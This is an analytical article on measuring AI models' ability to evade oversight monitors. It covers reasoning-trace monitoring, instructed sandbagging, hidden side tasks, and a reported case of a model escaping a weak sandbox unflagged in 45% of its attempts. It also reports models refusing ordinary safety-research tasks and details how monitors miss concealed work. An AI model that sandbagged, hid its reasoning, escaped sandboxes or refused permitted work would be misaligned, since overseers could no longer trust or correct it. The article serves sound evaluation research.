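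Some of the tendency to narrate remains. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to get past the restrictions of a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code) while working on an ordinary programming task. When it used more reasoning effort, it was less successful at evading a monitor that read only its reasoning. OpenAI thinks a longer trace gives the model more chances to mention the side task by mistake. AISI likewise found that Astra's control diminishes significantly over longer stretches of reasoning. Narration may therefore still help a monitor on long tasks, though less reliably than when traces opened with the plan.

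The other half of METR's finding, that its actors could not disguise reasoning they needed to write down, has held up better. Astra apparently can't do this either. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol mathematics problems as side tasks hidden within software work, choosing problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Neither model solved one undetected. GPT-5.6 Sol failed almost completely on some problems it could usually solve when they were its only task. Astra solved those problems, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions always detected the mathematics. OpenAI infers that Astra cannot conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

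This is stronger evidence of a real limit than the old narration results, because the monitor had to find the work on its own. But the model was still following a test instruction, and it may not have tried as hard as it could. The monitor also had an easier job than most because OpenAI told it to look for irrelevant mathematics. An operator can't be that specific without knowing what kind of hidden task to expect.

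### Older results after the decline

When a model nearly always states its plan, its evasion score is close to zero whatever its other abilities are. Suppose a model engages with the task in 90% of runs, completes the side task in 80% of those in which it does not state its plan, and gets half of the completed tasks past the monitor. If it leaves its plan unstated 1.7% of the time, its score is 0.6%, and if it does so 60.9% of the time, its score is 22%. The 1.7% and 60.9% rates come from the controllability benchmark and are only illustrative here. The score could rise about 36-fold without the model becoming any better at its side task or any subtler in its actions.

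OpenAI's sandbagging test shows how sudden such a change can be. The company told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. Giving a wrong answer on purpose takes little or no written reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning depends on the model stating what it is doing. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor recognised nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. A developer who relied on the result for Sol would have missed about nine in ten deliberate errors by the next model.

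The Russian business outlet Инк, reporting on OpenAI's November study, writes that in separate tests models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. It gives no figures, so it's hard to say how much weight this deserves against the sandbagging result. Pachocki and colleagues, who carried out the study, call this controllability an imperfect proxy but still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. A finding about the newest model fits that expectation. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

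METR's results with reasoning mode on are evidence of how two Claude models behaved in 2025, not a reason for confidence about later models. The same applies to the 80% catch rate against GPT-5, to the extent that it depended on GPT-5 mentioning the side task. METR's AUROC figures with reasoning mode off are more likely to hold for later models, because those actors attempted the disguise and the monitors caught them anyway.

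But even those figures apply only to reasoning that the model needs to write down. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can be missing from a chain of thought even when the model needs it. The researchers gave open models difficult medical diagnoses, without telling them to hide anything, and compared how often a model reached the right diagnosis with and without a particular fact about the patient. If the success rate is p₁ with the fact and p₀ without it, the fact must have influenced at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the correct answers. For example, if the rates are 50% and 40%, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers.

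The researchers then looked only at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought. The patient's sex influenced the diagnosis in at least 19% of the correct responses, and a clinical attribute did in at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues suggest that such a fact can affect the answer without needing written steps, even though the rest of the diagnosis needs them. A motive for sabotage might work the same way. The model would write out the technical work, as METR's actors had to write out their physics, but the monitor would find nothing there about why the model was doing it.

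## Refusals and half-hearted attempts in test records

Evaluators can easily count the cases where a model announces its instruction or openly refuses a task, but when a model silently drops a task or does only a small part of it, they have to infer what happened from what is missing. AISI's two rounds of tests for sabotage of AI safety research, published in November 2025 and April 2026, are useful here even though nobody told the models to sabotage anything or hide from a monitor. Some of the models still refused much of the work.

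### Refusals of ordinary research work

In the 2025 round, Souly and colleagues had each model act as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and supplied the output of the assistant's tools. A typical job was to write training data that would make an AI model less inclined to preserve itself. The assistant could sabotage the research by doing the job badly. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models tested, but Sonnet 4.5 and the preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 refused much less often.

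Anthropic reproduced the refusals with its own coding requests. Claude 4.5 models refused about 60% of these requests, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 14%. Nobody at the company had reported refusals as an obstacle in daily work, beyond sometimes having to reword a prompt. Anthropic thinks the models were reacting to language that is common in attempted misuse, such as a user justifying a request in advance. All of its test requests included background about the user and the project, which may have provoked some of the refusals.

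In AISI's scenarios, the purpose of the research affected refusals most. Both models refused far more often when the work would curb a model's self-preservation or its habit of reporting wrongdoing than when it would improve a model's mathematics. They sometimes objected that they shouldn't take part in their own training. But the overall refusal rate stayed the same when the researchers made the work about a different model, so the reason a model gives for refusing may not be what caused the refusal.

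Anthropic investigated a refusal by Opus 4.6 because the model's stated reason looked suspicious. It had declined to help make safety tests more realistic, saying that this would undermine safety tests, which made little sense. Researchers looked at the model's features, patterns of internal activity that they had linked to particular concepts. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were already active while the model was reading the prompt, and no new ones for concealment or false excuses appeared when it gave its reason. This is some evidence that Opus 4.6 did take the request to be harmful and was not inventing an excuse, but it comes from a single example and depends on the quality of the researchers' list of features.

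Extended reasoning slightly reduced refusals by the Opus 4.5 preview but made little difference to Sonnet 4.5's. In its traces, the preview sometimes considered refusing, then decided it was overthinking the implications and did the task. Anthropic later found a related effect in SHADE-Arena, an instructed evasion test that pairs a long ordinary task with a harmful side task. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 attempted the side task more often when given more room to reason, reaching over 90% of runs at maximum effort. Evasion scores at different reasoning settings may therefore be based on different numbers of attempts.

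Some of AISI's scenarios had no user and gave the assistant a tool for reporting that it had finished. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often used this tool without attempting the task. If a model stopped work without using it, an automatic message asked it to continue. After two or three such messages, the models sometimes reconsidered whether the task was really harmful and began to comply. At least in those runs, the models had at first been unwilling to do the task, not unable. A test without these follow-up messages would have recorded the same runs as refusals.

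The model playing the user could also rewind a conversation and try another approach, often because the assistant had refused. One scenario could therefore have several versions, so Souly and colleagues counted outcomes in three ways, based on the last version, any version, or the share of all versions. If a model refuses twice and then complies, its refusal rate for that scenario is 0% based on the last version, 100% based on any version, and 67% based on the share of all versions.

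An instruction to evade a monitor sounds far more like misuse than most of these research tasks. Sonnet 4.5 once declined even to help format text describing AISI's scenarios. Such models would probably refuse some side tasks in an instructed evasion test, although AISI's study doesn't show how many.

### Partial help from newer models

By April 2026, models had almost stopped openly refusing this work. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports near-zero refusals by the two newest models tested, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, across 297 scenarios. Neither model sabotaged the research of its own accord.

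In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview refused 18% of the requests with extended reasoning on, up from 12% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic says most of these were partial refusals, in which Mythos Preview engaged seriously with the user and offered to build the parts it considered safe.

These results don't necessarily conflict. AISI had models complete whole tasks on their own, whereas Anthropic sent single requests from a user, who could have replied to an offer of partial help. The graders may also have separated refusal from compliance differently. A grader who has to choose between the two could put partial help in either category, and counting it as compliance would remove most of the 18%.

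Partial help is especially misleading in an evasion test. Suppose a side task has four steps and the model carries out only the three it finds harmless. It fails the side task, and the transcript shows real work followed by failure, much as it would if the model had reached the limit of its ability. To tell the difference, an evaluator would have to notice that the missing step was the objectionable one.

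Newer models still refuse tasks that look like attacks. On SHADE-Arena, when the side task involved weapons, data theft or disabling monitoring, Mythos Preview refused more often than the models Anthropic compared it with. In AISI's later sandbox tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, according to 凤凰网.

### Models told to do badly

In OpenAI's sandbagging tests, one model did not follow an instruction, for reasons that are still unclear. The company used 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and 50 tasks from an internal software benchmark, with three attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra worked normally in one condition. In the others, OpenAI told them to do badly, to do badly knowing that a monitor was reading their reasoning, or to do badly and avoid detection.

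On the multiple-choice questions, both models sandbagged as instructed, and their accuracy dropped as described earlier. On the software tasks, Sol showed no sandbagging even when told to sandbag. The monitor's recall for Sol was therefore undefined (zero divided by zero), and OpenAI left it out. Reporting an evasion rate of zero instead would have suggested that Sol had tried to deceive the monitor and failed.

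OpenAI calculated recall on questions that a model answered correctly under normal conditions but incorrectly when told to do badly. A monitor that read only the reasoning and looked specifically for sandbagging had about the same recall on Astra's multiple-choice answers whether or not Astra was told about the monitor. Recall fell below 11%, as reported earlier, only when Astra was instructed to avoid detection. On the software tasks, the same instruction reduced recall on Astra to zero.

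OpenAI also tried the first layer of its production monitoring, which read the full transcript except the instruction to do badly. On the multiple-choice questions, its recall was close to zero for both models in every condition. On the software tasks, it caught fewer than half of the cases when OpenAI hadn't told the model to avoid detection and 2.1% when it had. The production monitor probably wasn't checking for the right thing. Its failure on Sol's multiple-choice answers isn't evidence of skilful concealment, because the specialised monitor caught nearly all of them even when Sol was trying to avoid detection.

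Sol underperformed as instructed on the multiple-choice questions, which rules out a general refusal to underperform. A reluctance to write bad code could still have led it to ignore the instruction and do the work properly. There was no second task to distract it, though it may have lost track of the instruction during a long piece of work. Lack of skill is the least plausible explanation, since a model that can write working code can also submit broken code, at least when it isn't asked to make the fault look innocent. Sol's reasoning traces might settle the matter if they contain a decision to ignore the instruction.

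OpenAI's sample was also too small to reliably detect a slight effect. If a model normally completes half the tasks and its attempts are independent, the difference in completion rate between two sets of 150 attempts has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, so a real five-point drop could easily go unnoticed.

Even on the multiple-choice questions, the models may not have made a full effort to score lower. A model that can answer 84.8% of the questions correctly could get nearly all of those wrong, yet both models still answered more than two-thirds of the questions correctly. They may have limited the drop to look plausible, or followed the instruction half-heartedly. Which explanation is right depends partly on how large a drop OpenAI asked for, which the system card doesn't specify.

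Counting only questions that a model answers correctly under normal conditions is a good way to rule out lack of knowledge. *Propensities Please* (2026) does this in a sandbagging test where the prompt gives the model a reason to score badly. But a model can answer a question correctly once and then unintentionally get it wrong. If it has a 70% chance of answering correctly, it will fail about 30% of repeat attempts, and some of those failures will look like sandbagging. Evaluators can estimate how many by running the normal condition twice. *Propensities Please* also excludes runs in which the model submitted no answer, some of which could be silent refusals.

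In a related test, OpenAI told the models to make their reasoning more or less revealing and measured the monitor's recall on coding runs in which they cheated. For Sol, recall was about the same under both instructions. For Astra, it was lower when the model was told to be less revealing, though Astra could not make itself easier to monitor than it was by default. A judge also picked which of two traces showed the cheating more visibly, and its choices shifted more for Astra than for Sol. Pairwise comparison can detect a weak attempt that recall misses, because a monitor may catch a partly disguised run as reliably as an undisguised one.

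Evaluators sometimes conclude that a model's effort was too poor for the result to be informative. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could take harmful actions so rarely that they would go unnoticed before release, and found the model "clearly under-elicited". It said this undermined its confidence in the results and that it had no replacement test ready.

### Mathematics hidden in software work

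Sol demonstrably did worse than it could in OpenAI's hidden mathematics tests, where it had to slip each answer into its code. It failed some side tasks that it could usually solve on their own, so a lack of mathematical skill can't explain those failures.

The comparison leaves at least three explanations open. Sol may have been distracted, because it had to keep track of a software project, a difficult problem and an instruction to be secretive. It may have been covertly unwilling and not attempted the mathematics. Or it may have tried to hide the mathematics by not writing it down. The problems needed written working, so a model that kept it out of the reasoning would probably get them wrong. Under this third explanation, Sol made a serious attempt and reached a real limit on its ability to conceal.

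OpenAI could distinguish distraction from the other two explanations by giving Sol both tasks without asking for secrecy. If Sol still failed, the likely cause would be the double workload. If it succeeded, the request for secrecy would have caused the earlier failure, and Sol's reasoning in that earlier test might show whether it had ignored the problem or tried to solve it in very few words. Yong and colleagues made this kind of comparison by running their side tasks with and without an instruction to hide.

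Distraction seems the most likely explanation. In the sandbagging test, Sol was willing to give wrong answers and was told to hide that it was doing so, which is evidence against a general refusal to deceive monitors. It also had little control over its reasoning, so it probably couldn't have suppressed its working so consistently. Astra solved the same side tasks, so a model can do both jobs at once, but this doesn't show whether Sol was trying.

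### How evaluators label refusals and weak attempts

Evaluators usually have a judge model label the runs and then check some of the labels by hand. This works well for open refusals in ordinary chat. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the judge matched the human verdict in 95 of 100 cases on whether a model had complied. Among the 77 non-compliant responses, the judge was about 99% accurate in recognising implicit non-compliance, where the model doesn't openly refuse.

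Partial compliance causes much more disagreement, even between people. *MUSE* (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a response fully complied was 0.61 between judge and human and 0.56 between two humans. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its three annotators disagreed over similar cases, such as a model that says it can't do something and then partly helps. Because people disagree this much, their labels don't provide a clear standard for correcting the judge.

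Judges can err in either direction. The *MUSE* judge identified 94% of the responses that humans considered full compliance, but humans agreed with only 58% of its full-compliance labels. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), the judge matched 18 of a human rater's 21 refusals. Of the 22 responses that the rater labelled "safe help" and the judge labelled differently, the judge called 15 compliance and six refusals. In an evasion test, a judge that overcounts compliance would count many token attempts as real ones, making the model look less capable of evasion than it was.

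*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two judge models with a human on 100 responses, chosen mainly because they were hard to judge. The judges agreed with each other on 89 responses and matched the human on 81 of those. In seven of the other eight, the judges saw a refusal or partial refusal where the human saw compliance. An evaluator who discarded such runs as refusals could remove real attempts that failed, which would make the model look better at evasion. Evaluators need to check a judge on their own transcripts before they can say which way it biases their results.

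Agent transcripts are longer than chat responses and harder to label. The judge used by Souly and colleagues flagged some runs as sabotage, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm, mostly because the model had a reasonable justification for doing less than its best. After checking by hand, AISI also attributed the sabotage flags in its 2026 round to judge errors.

Anthropic used a judge to screen 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. A researcher then read the twenty that scored above a cut-off and found one possible case of sandbagging, in which Mythos Preview chose a lower-scoring answer to make its cheating look less suspicious. In five others, the model submitted a good answer before refusing to take part, so the refusal did not affect its score. In another, the judge had seen only part of a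 long transcript and mistook work in progress for an incomplete submission.

Anthropic's review shows how often the judge wrongly flagged a transcript, but not how many weak attempts it missed. To estimate that number, someone would have to read a random sample of the roughly 980 transcripts the judge passed. Even if a sample of 100 contained no weak attempts, the 3/K bound would allow for weak attempts in up to about 3% of the passed transcripts, or about 29.

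For silent refusals, evaluators can look at what the model did instead of what it wrote. In its sabotage tests, OpenAI uses a program to inspect the simulated services and determine whether the model completed the side task. A similar program could record whether the model took the first necessary step, which would separate many silent refusals from failed attempts. If a model took that step and then gave up, the program would still count it as having tried.

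## Scoring the attempt separately from its success

After labelling each run as an attempt or a refusal, evaluators must decide how refusals count towards the score. Suppose one model attempts the hidden task in all 100 runs and evades the monitor in 16. A second model attempts it in only 20 of 100 runs but also evades the monitor in 16. If refusals count as failures, both score 16%, but the second model is much better at evasion, and its score could rise to about 80% if something stopped it refusing.

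These models differ in their attempt rate and their conditional evasion rate. The attempt rate, e, is the share of runs in which the model tries to carry out the instruction. The conditional evasion rate, s, is the share of counted attempts that succeed without the monitor flagging them. The first model has an e of 100% and an s of 16%, while the second has an e of 20% and an s of 80%. Multiplying e by s gives the share of all runs that succeed unflagged, which is 16% for both models. In the chain of probabilities described earlier, e is the first factor and s combines the other three.

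Both numbers depend on how evaluators distinguish a token attempt from a refusal. Suppose a model succeeds unflagged in 18 of 100 runs and an evaluator counts 40 runs as attempts, so e is 40% and s is 45%. A stricter evaluator might exclude ten of the failed attempts as too weak, which would lower e to 30% and raise s to 60% but leave their product at 18%. Evaluators should set the rule before they know which runs succeeded, because anyone who discards failures afterwards can raise s almost at will.

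### AISI's sandbox test of December 2026

A recent AISI test shows how much the choice of denominator matters. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs it attempted. AISI excluded the 64% of runs that the model refused. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the refusals presumably came from the model's own training rather than an external filter. These figures come from 凤凰网's account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the report behind it.

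If the model refused in 64% of runs, it made an attempt in the other 36%. With 45% of those attempts going unnoticed, it succeeded in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45 = 0.162). If it had also succeeded in every run it refused, the figure would have been about 80% (0.162 + 0.64 = 0.802).

Both results are approximate because the 64% covers all of the model's test runs, which may include runs in better-protected sandboxes, while the 45% applies only to the weakest sandbox. If the model refused only half of its runs in that sandbox, the results would be 22.5% and 72.5%.

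The denominator also affects how Mythos 5.2 compares with other models. Models that AISI had tested earlier escaped unnoticed in fewer than 15% of their attempts. A model that succeeded in 14% of its attempts and never refused would have nearly the same score over all runs as Mythos 5.2, although Mythos 5.2 was about three times as likely to succeed when it tried. The newest model in the test, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, succeeded in 32% of its attempts. If it tried to escape in more than about half of its runs, it escaped unnoticed more often over all runs than Mythos 5.2 did. 凤凰网 gives no refusal rate for DERWENT, so readers can't tell which model scored higher over all runs.

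Leaving out refusals suits AISI's purpose of measuring monitorability, since a refused run contains nothing for a monitor to catch.

The 45% figure doesn't measure whether Mythos 5.2 can hide its reasoning, because the monitor never read the reasoning. The model could have written out its whole plan there without affecting the result. 凤凰网 doesn't mention whether AISI told the models to avoid the monitor or only to get out.

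### Bounds on the score without refusals

The same calculation works for any test with refusals. Let r be the success rate the model would have had on the runs it refused. If it had attempted every run, its score would have been

P = es + (1 − e)r

The test doesn't reveal r, but r must lie between 0 and 1, so

es ≤ P ≤ es + (1 − e)

Statisticians use the same kind of worst-case bounds for surveys in which some people don't answer. The gap between the bounds is 1 − e, the refusal rate. If a model refuses 64% of the time, the gap is 64 percentage points, no matter how many of its attempts succeed. Running the test more times won't narrow the gap unless the model refuses less often.

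Reporting s as the model's evasion ability amounts to assuming that r equals s, in other words that the refused runs would have gone as well as the rest. To see how much depends on that assumption, readers can pick a score t that would worry them and calculate the value of r at which P reaches it:

r = (t − es) / (1 − e)

For Mythos 5.2 and a worrying score of 50%, r is (0.5 − 0.162) / 0.64, or about 53%, so the model would only have to do slightly better on the runs it refused than on the ones it attempted. For a score of 20%, r is about 6%, so Mythos 5.2 would escape unnoticed less than 20% of the time in this sandbox only if it almost always failed on the runs it refused.

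The upper bound is a worst case, not an estimate. Mythos 5.2 failed in 55% of its attempts, and there is no reason to think it would have succeeded in every run it didn't attempt. The lower bound doesn't predict behaviour in use either, because it assumes that the model would keep refusing as often. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. If suspicion of a test contributed to its refusals, it might refuse less often when it isn't suspicious.

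Refusals also make s less certain, because they leave fewer attempts to estimate it from. 凤凰网 doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 100, s would be estimated from 36 attempts, and 16 successes would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 60%. If all 100 runs had been attempts and 45 had succeeded, the interval would be about 36% to 55%.

### Which runs remain after dropping refusals

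It isn't safe to assume that r equals s, because models don't refuse at random. They mostly refuse tasks that look harmful, and their reasoning may be easier or harder to hide on the tasks they attempt than on the ones they refuse.

In the invented example below, two models have the same ability. Each succeeds without being flagged in 60% of its attempts at mild-looking tasks and 20% of its attempts at alarming ones. Model A attempts 90% of each kind, while Model B attempts 90% of the mild-looking tasks but only 10% of the alarming ones.

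| | Mild-looking tasks (50 runs) | Alarming tasks (50 runs) | Share of attempts | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 27 of 45 attempts | 9 of 45 attempts | 36 of 90 (40%) | 36% |
| Model B | 27 of 45 attempts | 1 of 5 attempts | 28 of 50 (56%) | 28% |

Model B looks better at evasion than Model A if the evaluator drops refusals, and worse if the evaluator counts them as failures. Both comparisons are wrong, because the two models have the same ability on each kind of task. When refusals are dropped, Model B's 56% is measured mostly on mild-looking tasks, while Model A's 40% is measured on an even mix of both kinds.

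The bias reverses if reasoning is easier to hide on the alarming tasks. With the two success rates swapped, Model A still succeeds in 40% of its attempts, but Model B's rate drops to 24% (12 of 50).

METR's tests provide some evidence for the first pattern. A strong monitor caught nearly every successful run on one of the attack-like side tasks that o3-pro almost always refused. In AISI's test, the monitor caught almost all the cases where getting out required the most complex actions. If Mythos 5.2 refused those more often than others, 45% is too high an estimate of its evasion rate across all the tasks. In a sandbagging test, the estimate could instead be too low. A deliberate wrong answer needs little or no written reasoning, so a model that objected to giving wrong answers would remove some of its easiest evasions from the count.

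Evaluators can partly correct for this by calculating s for each task separately and then weighting all tasks equally. In the example, that gives 40% for both models. The correction is impossible if a model always refuses a task, and unreliable if it nearly always does. Model B's success rate on alarming tasks comes from five attempts, so one more success would have doubled it.

Selection can also happen among runs of the same task. A model might begin, see no way to continue without being noticed, and then decline. If the evaluator labels such runs as refusals, the remaining attempts will be the ones that looked more likely to succeed, and s will be too high even for that one task.

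Another option is to compare models only on tests where all of them showed enough of the target behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, does this with its monitoring tests. If any model in a figure shows too little of the behaviour on a test, the paper drops that test for every model in the figure. Comparisons within a figure are then fair, but averages in different figures may cover different tests. A single model that refuses a lot can also remove the most alarming tests from every model's average, which may be the ones a developer cares about most.

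### Four scores from the same runs

Evaluators have used several denominators besides attempts. The next table gives invented outcomes for 100 runs, with the same refusal rate as Mythos 5.2 and a similar conditional rate.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Refused | 64 |
| Attempted the side task, failed, not flagged | 7 |
| Attempted the side task, failed, flagged | 5 |
| Completed the side task, flagged | 8 |
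| Completed the side task, not flagged | 16 |

METR's percent uncaught would be 16%, because its denominator is all runs. AISI's convention is to divide by only the 36 attempts, which gives 44%. An evaluator who divided by only the 24 completed side tasks would report 67%. Counting the refusals as successes would give 80%.

In a test described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy storage system because the model rarely did so unprompted. OpenAI then calculated the monitor's recall, the share of attacks it detected, using only successful attacks. This doesn't show whether trying to hide made the model worse at the task. Suppose a model completes 80 attacks when it isn't hiding, and the monitor misses eight. When told to hide, the model completes only ten, and the monitor misses five. The miss rate rises from 10% to 50%, but undetected successful attacks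 fall from eight to five.

Failed attempts matter too, especially if the model can try again. Suppose a model keeps trying until it either succeeds unnoticed or gets flagged, with the same chances each time. If u is the chance that an attempt succeeds unnoticed and c is the chance that the monitor flags it, the model eventually gets through with probability

u / (u + c)

In the example, 16 attempts succeeded unnoticed and the monitor flagged 13, so the probability is 16/29, or 55%. That is higher than the 44% for a single attempt because the model could try again after the seven failures that went unnoticed. If the monitor had flagged none of the 12 failures, the probability would be 67%. The same question arises for Mythos 5.2, because the 55% of attempts that fell short include both failures to get out and escapes that raised an alarm, and 凤凰网 doesn't report how many there were of each.

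The meaning of "caught" also varies. In a sabotage test set in its own codebase, OpenAI found that Astra almost never evaded a specialised monitor that was given the full transcript and tuned to flag generously. OpenAI also tested its production monitoring system, which sorts alerts by priority, and found that Astra sometimes avoided triggering a top-priority alert, the kind that pages the security team. This second test counts a run as an evasion even if the system flagged it at a lower priority.

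### Refusals counted as successes

OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some of its tests of biological knowledge. It trains its models to refuse some requests in this area or to answer them only partly, so a raw score can understate what a model knows. On a 60-question multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%. When OpenAI counted these refusals and partial answers as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. The threshold for concern was 80%, the score of the answers that experts most often gave, so Astra crossed it only with the adjusted score.

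These two scores are the lower and upper bounds from before, and together they reveal the rest. If L is the lower score and U the upper one, the refusal rate is U − L, and the score on the questions the model did answer is

L / (1 − (U − L))

For the 60 questions, this means 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers. Astra was right on 86% of the questions it answered. The table applies the same formula to all four tests for which OpenAI published both scores. The two calculated columns assume that refusals earned no credit in the lower score.

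| Test | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right | Refusal rate (calculated) | Score on answered questions (calculated) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 26.7% | 86% | 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 7.3% | 60% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 4.0% | 43% | 54% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 15.0% | 57% | 36.4% |

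How refusals are treated changes the verdict only in the first row. On the other three tests, both scores fall on the same side of the threshold, so the verdict would be the same whatever Astra had answered instead of refusing.

Counting refusals as successes makes sense for deciding whether to take precautions, but it is a poor way to track changes in ability, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI notes that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability. In an evasion test, counting refusals as successes would make a model look more dangerous each time its developer trained it to refuse more.

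### g-mean² and how often the behaviour occurs

Models also differ in how often they show the behaviour that a monitor is supposed to catch, which makes common measures of monitor performance such as accuracy and F1 hard to compare across models. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged runs that contain the behaviour. Both can change when the share of runs containing the behaviour changes, even if the monitor is no better or worse.

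Guan and colleagues use g-mean² instead, which is recall (the true positive rate, or TPR) multiplied by the true negative rate (TNR):

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor with a true positive rate and a true negative rate of 99% has a g-mean² of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, regardless of how many runs are guilty. Its F1 is 0.99 when half the runs are guilty, but only about 0.17 when one in a thousand is, because most of its flags are then false alarms.

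A monitor that flags everything has a true negative rate of zero, so its g-mean² is zero. But if 90 of 100 runs should be flagged, its F1 would be about 0.95. A monitor that flags runs by tossing a coin gets a g-mean² of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The name comes from the geometric mean, which is the square root of the same product. Guan and colleagues leave out the square root so that mistakes lower the score more sharply. Their monitors rarely raised false alarms, so in practice g-mean² was often close to recall.

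G-mean² gives recall and the true negative rate equal weight, which an operator may not want. In the example used earlier to explain recall, the monitor caught 75% of guilty runs and flagged only 5% of innocent ones, a true negative rate of 95%, for a g-mean² of 0.7125. Lowering the cut-off raised recall to 90% and cut the true negative rate to 80%, for a g-mean² of 0.72. The score hardly changed, although false alarms quadrupled.

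g-mean² also doesn't solve the problem of selection. It stays the same if a model misbehaves less often but in the same ways. If the model drops only the misbehaviour that is easiest to spot, the monitor's recall falls on what is left, and the model looks harder to monitor even though it has only become better behaved.

Recall can't be calculated for a model that never shows the behaviour, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on the software sandbagging test. When Guan and colleagues released part of their test set in April 2026, they also published minimums for reporting a score. For most kinds of test, they require at least three runs or problems that show the behaviour. This minimum is low, because a monitor that missed 63% of such runs would still have about a 5% chance of catching all three.

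Guan and colleagues also found that a trend in their results came from how they had selected cases. They tested a model at successive stages of reinforcement learning, comparing its answers to each question with and without a prompt change meant to make it underperform. They used only questions on which the change seemed to produce more wrong answers. The trend was a fall in g-mean² late in training, which had suggested that the model was getting better at hiding deliberate mistakes.

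The change to the prompt had almost stopped having an effect. Many questions still showed a small increase in wrong answers by chance, as about half would if the change had no effect. The monitor found no sign of sandbagging on those questions because the model wasn't sandbagging, but the calculation counted each one as a miss. The researchers read some of the answers and found that many of the late mistakes were on questions where the prompt had little effect, and that these mistakes often weren't the wrong answer the prompt had hinted at.

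A stricter filter would have removed many of these questions but exaggerated the effect. When the same answers are used both to select questions and to measure the effect, questions qualify partly through luck and the effect looks too large. Guan and colleagues now split the answers to each question at random, using 60% to decide whether the question qualifies and the remaining 40% to calculate the score. From about step 600 of training, fewer than 10% of questions qualify, which is below their minimum for this kind of test, so they no longer report a score for those stages.

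An evasion test could go wrong in the same way if evaluators mistook silent refusals for attempts. The monitor would not flag the ordinary transcript, and the evaluators would count it as a successful evasion. Checking that the model completed the side task prevents this error, which is one advantage of METR's percent uncaught.

### Numbers that readers need

Seven counts are enough to calculate all of these scores for a given monitor and cut-off. Five are the outcome counts in the table of 100 runs, from refusals to completed side tasks that the monitor didn't flag. The other two are the number of innocent runs and how many of them the monitor flagged. If the monitor flagged three of 60 innocent runs, for example, its true negative rate would be 95%. It flagged eight of the 24 completed side tasks in the table, so its g-mean² would be 0.33 × 0.95, or about 0.32.

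Evaluators should give these counts for each task, because totals don't show which tasks the model refused. They should also state how they told a perfunctory attempt from a refusal, what the monitor could read, which cut-off they used and what kind of alert counted as catching the model. If they reran refused scenarios until the model agreed, they should report how many tries that took.

If a report has room for only two percentages, the most useful are the evasion score with refusals counted as failures and the score with refusals counted as successes. Readers can work out the attempt rate and the conditional evasion rate from those, as with OpenAI's biology tests. A conditional rate published without the attempt rate isn't enough to work out either score. Without DERWENT's refusal rate, for example, its 32% could mean almost any score up to 32% with refusals counted as failures, and almost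 any score from 32% to 100% with refusals counted as successes.

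## Helpful-only models and red-team framing

The two bounds on Claude Mythos 5.2's score are far apart because the model refused 64% of its runs, and nobody knows how those runs would have gone. To find out, evaluators can test a version of the model that developers have not trained to refuse, or tell the ordinary version that the exercise is an authorised safety test and see whether it takes part.

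### What a helpful-only model is

A helpful-only model is a version of a model without harmlessness training, Anthropic's term for the training that makes a model decline harmful requests. A helpful-only model should therefore follow an instruction to deceive a monitor about as readily as an instruction to fix a bug. A developer can make one by leaving out harmlessness training or by training a finished model to stop refusing.

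Either method requires access to the weights, so only the developer can make a helpful-only version of a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra. These versions would also help with dangerous requests, so developers keep them in-house or share them with selected testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that outside evaluators may receive versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. OpenAI gave a helpful-only version of Astra to SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

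OpenAI also called SecureBio's version "bio-railfree", which suggests the company had removed its refusals in biology. Such a model might still refuse to deceive a monitor, so anyone using a helpful-only version for an evasion test should measure its attempt rate before assuming it will comply.

### Refusals with the safeguards off

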